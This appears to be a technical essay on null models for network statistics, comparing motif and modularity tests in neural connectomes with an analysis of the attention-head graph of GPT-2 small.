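Ron Milo, Uri Alon and colleagues made this kind of test popular with *Network Motifs* (2002). They counted every pattern of three or four connected nodes in several networks and compared the counts with those in degree-preserving rewirings. One pattern that was more common in the real networks was the feed-forward loop, in which A connects to both B and C, and B connects to C. They found 125 of these loops in the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, against 90 ± 10 in the rewired versions. They suggested that motifs are basic building blocks with specific functions.

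Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected in 2004 that nearness alone could produce such motifs. They placed nodes on a grid and connected nearby nodes more often than distant ones. The resulting network had more feed-forward loops than its rewired versions, although nothing in it had a function. If A is near B and B is near C, then A is probably near C too, so connections tend to form triangles. Rewiring swaps the ends of edges without regard to distance, which breaks up these triangles.

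Milo and colleagues replied that the toy network did not reproduce the full pattern of motifs in the real ones. The direction of connections offers one way to test whether nearness explains the motifs. The three edges of a triangle can point in eight arrangements, of which six are feed-forward loops and two are feedback loops, in which the edges run in a circle. If nearness determines which neurons connect and each edge points either way at random, there should be three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop. In 2005 Shalev Itzkovitz and Alon showed that this ratio doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how quickly connections become rarer with distance, and concluded that geometry alone does not account for the motifs in neuronal networks. The objection to the null model was still right, because an excess over degree-preserving rewirings does not by itself show that a motif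 has a function.

Newer maps allow a more direct control for nearness. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Connectomics Reveals General Wiring Rule in Mouse Visual Cortex*, used MICrONS, a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain that includes recordings of many of its neurons' responses to videos. They compared connected neurons with pairs whose branches pass close to each other without connecting. Neurons that respond to similar visual features connected more often than nearness could explain, but neurons that respond to similar parts of the visual field did not.

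### How the null changed conclusions in 2026

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tested whether the wiring of a fly's visual system helps an artificial network learn to detect the direction of a moving edge. The network has 45,669 nodes and about 1.5 million connections. The table shows how much higher the loss and average activity were with randomised wiring than with the real wiring after five training steps. Positive numbers favour the real wiring.

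| Starting parameters | Randomised wiring | Difference in loss | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real wiring | Same number of edges | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Random | Same number of edges | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Random | Same degrees | 0.000 | −0.011 |

Both networks in the original comparison started from parameters trained on the real wiring, and the real wiring looked much better. When both started from random parameters, its advantage in loss disappeared and only a small advantage in activity remained. The advantage in activity also disappeared with degree-preserving rewiring.

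The last step is weaker evidence than it looks because Dhiman made only 250,000 swaps, or about 0.17 per edge, which left at least two-thirds of the edges in the "rewired" network in their original places. Two networks that are mostly the same will tend to show no difference. The result for loss doesn't depend on this null, because the advantage had already disappeared in the comparison with fully random wiring. But all the comparisons cover only five or ten training steps, so an advantage could still appear later.

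A stricter null can also weaken a result without overturning it. *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Yad on the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Networks with the real wiring retained a direction better than 29 of 30 randomly wired networks, but better than only 24 of 30 degree-preserving ones. The Monte Carlo p-values are 2/31 (0.065) and 7/31 (0.23), so neither comparison establishes an advantage.

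Weighted graphs have a further problem, because a swap also forces the researcher to decide where the weights go. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, used maps of human brains as fixed networks and trained only a final layer to read their output. Earlier studies had found that real connectomes do better at such tasks than rewired ones. Bertamini and colleagues split that advantage into two parts:

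$$\frac{s(A)-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\bar s_\omega(A)-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{s(A)-\bar s_\omega(A)}{\sigma}.$$

Here $s(A)$ is the real network's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewired networks' scores. The new term, $\bar s_\omega(A)$, is the average score of the real wiring after reassigning its weights by the same rule as in the null. The first fraction on the right is the effect of the wiring, and the second is the effect of where the weights are placed. In 200 adult brains, the average advantage over degree-preserving rewirings was 0.98 standard deviations, of which 0.70 came from the wiring. Weight placement accounted for the remaining 28%. It accounted for 56% and 75% of the advantage over two nulls that try to preserve node strength.

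Those two nulls differ in how accurately they preserve node strength. One sorts the weights once and gives the largest to the edges between the strongest nodes. Although this method is meant to match node strengths, those in the resulting networks correlated with the originals at only 0.876. The other adjusts the weights step by step until the strengths match, and reached 0.9998. The one-pass sort is a simplified version of a procedure from Rubinov and Sporns (2011), *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, which updates its targets after placing each weight and reached 0.992. Even with that procedure, weight placement made up 96% of the advantage, so a comparison with a null that preserves strength accurately still doesn't test wiring alone.

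In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) applied several nulls to one simulated network of 2,825 neurons from a fly larva. How strongly the network amplifies its input depended mostly on degrees and weights. One measure of amplification was 1.325 for the real wiring, 1.309 on average for 1,000 rewirings with matched degrees and weights, and 2.079 for an unstructured random network. The real value is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean of the rewirings, but only about 1% higher.

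Where the activity goes depends much more on the exact wiring. When a few input neurons are active, the activity reaches about a fifth of the real network but two-thirds of a rewired one. The difference also appeared in another 1,000 rewirings that kept the number of connections between each pair of cell classes. Therianos withdrew a different finding, about a region called the lateral horn, because 36% of random sets of the same number of neurons gave equally extreme results.

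Cell classes can also explain an apparent effect of wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled how flies learn to associate odours with reward or punishment. Shuffling the output connections among cells of the same subtype made no clear difference in 97% of the parameter settings, so which individual cell connects where hardly mattered for this task. Shuffling across subtypes did matter, but the direction of the effect depended on properties that a connectome does not contain, such as how easily each cell type becomes active. The model was 0.09 more accurate with the real wiring than with the shuffled wiring when Liu chose the best settings for each, but 0.09 less accurate when the settings also had to agree with recordings from real flies. This reversal also held against spatially constrained nulls. But the model failed to learn at the settings closest to the recordings,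 so Liu attributes the disadvantage to the model and not to the fly's wiring.

### From neurons to attention heads

Most of these constraints have a counterpart in a transformer.

| In a connectome | In a transformer |
|---|---|
| Degree or strength | A head's total coupling with later readers, or with earlier writers |
| Physical distance | Number of layers between writer and reader |
| Cell class | Type of component, such as head or neuron, and route (keys, queries or values) |
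| No equivalent | Writers must be in earlier layers than their readers |

Layer order rules out many swaps. The edges L4H11→L5H5 and L2H3→L8H6 can become L4H11→L8H6 and L2H3→L5H5. But L0H1→L4H2 and L5H3→L9H1 can't swap receiving heads, because L5H3 would then write to L4H2, which is in an earlier layer.

It also has a helpful consequence. Write $\ell$ for a node's layer. The total separation of two edges is the same before and after any swap:

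$$(\ell_b-\ell_a)+(\ell_d-\ell_c) = (\ell_d-\ell_a)+(\ell_b-\ell_c).$$

Degree-preserving rewiring can't change the average distance between connected heads, because that average depends only on how many outgoing and incoming edges each layer has. In GPT-2 small, the linked pairs in Wang's head graph are 5.07 layers apart on average, compared with 4.33 for all eligible pairs. Wang takes this as evidence of long-range communication, which it may be, but every degree-preserving rewiring of the graph would have the same average. To preserve the whole distribution of distances as well, a researcher can let two edges swap endpoints only if their writing heads are in the same layer or their reading heads are.

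A test for hubs needs a null model that accounts for layer order. Wang finds that layers 0 and 1 mostly contain broadcasting heads, which many later heads read, and that later layers mostly contain receivers. But a head in layer 0 has 132 possible readers, while a head in layer 10 has 12. The graph links 7.5% of eligible pairs. If every eligible pair were equally likely to be linked, a layer-0 head would have about ten readers and a layer-10 head about one, so we would expect this division between early and late layers by chance. A layer-0 head with 20 readers would be more surprising, because 20 is 3.3 standard deviations above the expected number. Even then, the head may only be writing along directions that many components share.

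Motifs also differ in a transformer because feedback loops are impossible within a single pass through the layers, so any three heads that are all linked form a feed-forward loop. GPT-2 small has 380,160 sets of three heads in different layers, and at a link rate of 7.5%, about 160 of them would form such loops by chance. Hubs would change that number, so degree-preserving rewiring is the better comparison.

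But Artzy-Randrup's objection also applies here, with shared directions in place of physical space. If three heads in different layers all read from and write to the same widely used direction, they will tend to form a feed-forward loop whether or not they work together. We can't distinguish these cases by the ratio of feed-forward to feedback loops, because there are no feedback loops to count.

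A version of Liu's within-class shuffle might test whether the middle head in a feed-forward loop relays anything. In the table of scores, a researcher could keep the writers' labels fixed and shuffle the readers' labels within each layer. This preserves every score, every layer separation and all the overlap due to shared directions, and breaks only the link between what a head reads and what it writes. If feed-forward loops were still as common after the shuffle, their frequency would be no evidence of relaying.

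### Where the analogy fails

Neuroscientists' maps of neural connections contain reconstruction errors. Yad and Nabila compared maps of the fly's compass circuit and found that changing the software used to detect connections in the same fly changed the map about 80% as much as the smallest difference between two flies. We know a transformer's weights exactly, so the nearest equivalent to reconstruction error is the researcher's choice of score and preprocessing. That choice can also change most of the edges in a diagram, but researchers can easily check its effect by repeating the analysis with different choices.

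The difference in what counts as an edge is more serious. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, and in the fly larva only about 1.4% of possible connections exist. In a transformer, every eligible pair of heads has a score, so the researcher must set a threshold to decide which pairs count as edges. Degrees, motifs and communities all depend on that threshold, so the test is worth repeating at several thresholds.

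Rewiring a transformer's head graph also doesn't produce a runnable network. In the models Dhiman rewired, a connection between two neurons is a single number, which can be moved before training the resulting network. An edge between transformer heads summarises a product of large matrices, so it has no single weight to move to another pair of heads. Rewired head graphs are therefore useful only for comparing statistics such as motif counts. To learn whether a pattern matters for behaviour, researchers can ablate the heads or patch the edges, which takes minutes in a small model and is difficult or impossible in most brains.

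### Communities in GPT-2's head graph

Wang's community analysis shows how much depends on the choice of null model. He linked two heads, ignoring direction, if at least one of the three routes between them had an edge that passed false discovery control, and weighted each link by the number of such routes. This gave 717 links connecting 133 of the 144 heads. The Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups as long as the division improves, found five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads.

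The usual measure of such a division is its modularity:

$$Q = \sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $L$ is the number of links in the graph, $l_s$ is the number inside community $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees of its members. The subtracted term is approximately the share of links that would fall inside the community if links were random and every node kept its degree. If the links are weighted, sums of weights replace the counts.

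Wang's division of the heads into communities has a modularity of 0.283. If the heads in each community have about the average number of links, roughly half of the link weight lies inside communities, compared with about a fifth if links were random. This seems to be strong evidence of communities.

The algorithm chose the communities to make modularity high. The modularity formula subtracts the amount expected by chance for a fixed division, but it does not correct for a search through all possible divisions. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) showed how much this search can raise modularity in a random graph. With 200 nodes and 2% of pairs linked, a typical group of about 29 nodes contains eight links, but the graph can usually be divided into seven groups of that size with about 36 links each. This division has a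 modularity of about 0.49, even though the graph has no communities.

They proposed an approximate formula for the highest modularity of a random graph with $N$ nodes in which each pair is linked with probability $p$:

$$Q \approx \left(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt N}\right)\left(\frac{2}{pN}\right)^{2/3}.$$

In 2006 Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, derived a different one from the physics of disordered magnets:

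$$Q \approx 0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

The head graph has $N = 133$ and $p = 717/8{,}778$, or 0.082, so $pN$ is about 10.9. For a random graph of the same size and density, the formulas give an expected modularity of 0.27 and 0.28, about the same as that of GPT-2's head graph.

Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula assumes five equal communities, the number at which modularity peaks in their calculation. Louvain also found five in the head graph, so the number of communities is unremarkable too. Reichardt and Bornholdt give another estimate, based on repeatedly dividing the graph in half, that fits sparse random graphs better. For the head graph, this estimate is between 0.30 and 0.33, depending on how the calculation treats density. The observed modularity is lower.

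McDiarmid and Skerman (2018), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, later proved that in large random graphs with an average degree of at least 1, the highest modularity falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{pN}$, as Reichardt and Bornholdt had predicted, and not with the power of 2/3. The proof does not establish the constant 0.97. The two formulas agree for a graph like this one, but for a large graph with an average degree of 100, the 2/3-power formula gives 0.07 and Reichardt and Bornholdt's gives 0.10. McDiarmid and Skerman suggest that, at a minimum, a division should not be called significant unless its modularity is higher than is typical for a random graph of the same density. The head graph doesn't clearly meet this requirement.

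These formulas also show why modularity is hard to compare between graphs. If Wang had used a stricter threshold and kept half as many links among the same heads, the modularity expected by chance would have risen from 0.28 to about 0.41.

### Corrections for weights, hubs and layers

The formulas describe unweighted graphs with roughly equal degrees, but the head graph is weighted and its degrees are probably unequal. Each link's weight is the number of selected edges it carries. Of the 717 links, 391 have weight 1, 318 have weight 2 and eight have weight 3, which gives 1,051 selected edges in total. Uneven weights add random variation, which lets the search reach a higher modularity by chance. In Reichardt and Bornholdt's calculation, they multiply the expected modularity by about $\sqrt{\langle w^2\rangle}/\langle w\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote averages over links. Here that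 factor is 1.06, which raises the estimate to about 0.30.

Hubs have the opposite effect. In Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, the expected modularity becomes

$$Q \approx 0.97\,\frac{\langle\sqrt k\rangle}{\langle k\rangle},$$

where $k$ is a node's degree. Suppose half of the heads had three links and the other half had between 18 and 19. The average degree would be the same as in the real graph, but the expected modularity would be about 8% lower, or 0.26 instead of 0.28. Louvain may also miss the best division, and its results ranged from 0.264 to 0.285 over ten random seeds, while the formulas estimate the best one.

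Layer order is harder to account for with a formula, but it affects how we should interpret the communities. Wang points out that each community spans at least eight of the 12 layers. But a random group of 19 heads, the size of the smallest community, would typically include heads from about ten layers. Heads in the same layer also can't be linked, which makes communities within a single layer less likely. We would therefore expect communities to span most of the layers even if the links were random.

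For comparison, the wiring of the fly larva has a modularity of 0.499. Therianos reports 0.090 for a rewired version with matched degrees and weights, and none of the 1,000 rewirings came near the real value. The communities in that network are obvious without careful corrections, but in GPT-2's head graph the corrections are as large as any difference there might be between the real and rewired graphs.

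### A rewiring test for the head graph

A proper test would replace the formulas with rewired versions of the graph itself:

1. Choose two links that carry the same combination of routes and exchange their readers. Reject the swap if a reader would not be in a later layer than its writer, or if the new link already exists.
2. Continue until the number of successful swaps is several times the number of links.
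3. Run Louvain with the same ten seeds and record the highest modularity.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 999 times and rank the real graph's highest value, 0.285, among the results.

The requirement in step 1 that the links carry the same routes could decide the result. A researcher might instead rewire the edges for keys, queries and values separately, which seems just as natural. In the real graph the routes often coincide, which is why 326 links have a weight above 1. After separate rewiring they would rarely coincide, and the 1,051 edges would form about 1,010 links. A denser graph has lower modularity by chance, here about 0.23. The real graph would then look significantly modular only because its routes overlap, which is unrelated to communities.

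A stricter version would also preserve the layer separations by swapping only links whose writers or readers are in the same layer. But even this null would be too easy to reject if many pairs of heads are linked because of shared directions.

The test should also record how closely the divisions from different seeds agree. Rubinov and Sporns found that in clearly modular networks the best divisions resemble one another, while in random networks very different divisions score almost equally well. Wang's divisions agree fairly closely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, their average agreement with the one he used is 0.84, and the lowest is 0.67. If rewired graphs typically reached only 0.4, the difference would be better evidence of communities than the modularity score is.

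Low modularity does not rule out communities. Reichardt and Bornholdt consider graphs with 128 nodes in four built-in groups, where each node has 16 links. If seven of those links stay within the group, a node is more than twice as likely to link to any given node in its own group as to one outside it. Yet the true division has a modularity of only 0.19, and a random graph of this density can reach about 0.23, so a search for the highest modularity may well return a different division.

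Small circuits are even easier to miss. McDiarmid and Skerman describe a known limit. If a set of connected nodes has no links to the rest of the graph and fewer than $\sqrt{2L}$ links in total, the division with the highest modularity never splits it. For the head graph, $\sqrt{2L}$ is about 38. Two circuits joined by a single link and isolated from the rest of the network would therefore stay in one community if they had fewer than about 38 links in total.

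Information from outside the graph gives a more sensitive test. In Wang's runs, all five induction heads fall in the same community with every seed. Five heads drawn at random from the 133 would do so only 0.2% of the time for a given division. A fairer control would draw the five heads from the same layers as the induction heads and match their numbers of links, because heads at similar depths may share partners for other reasons. Ablating that community also destroyed most of the model's copying, while ablating matched random sets did not. Together, these two results are much better evidence for the community than a modularity of 0.283.
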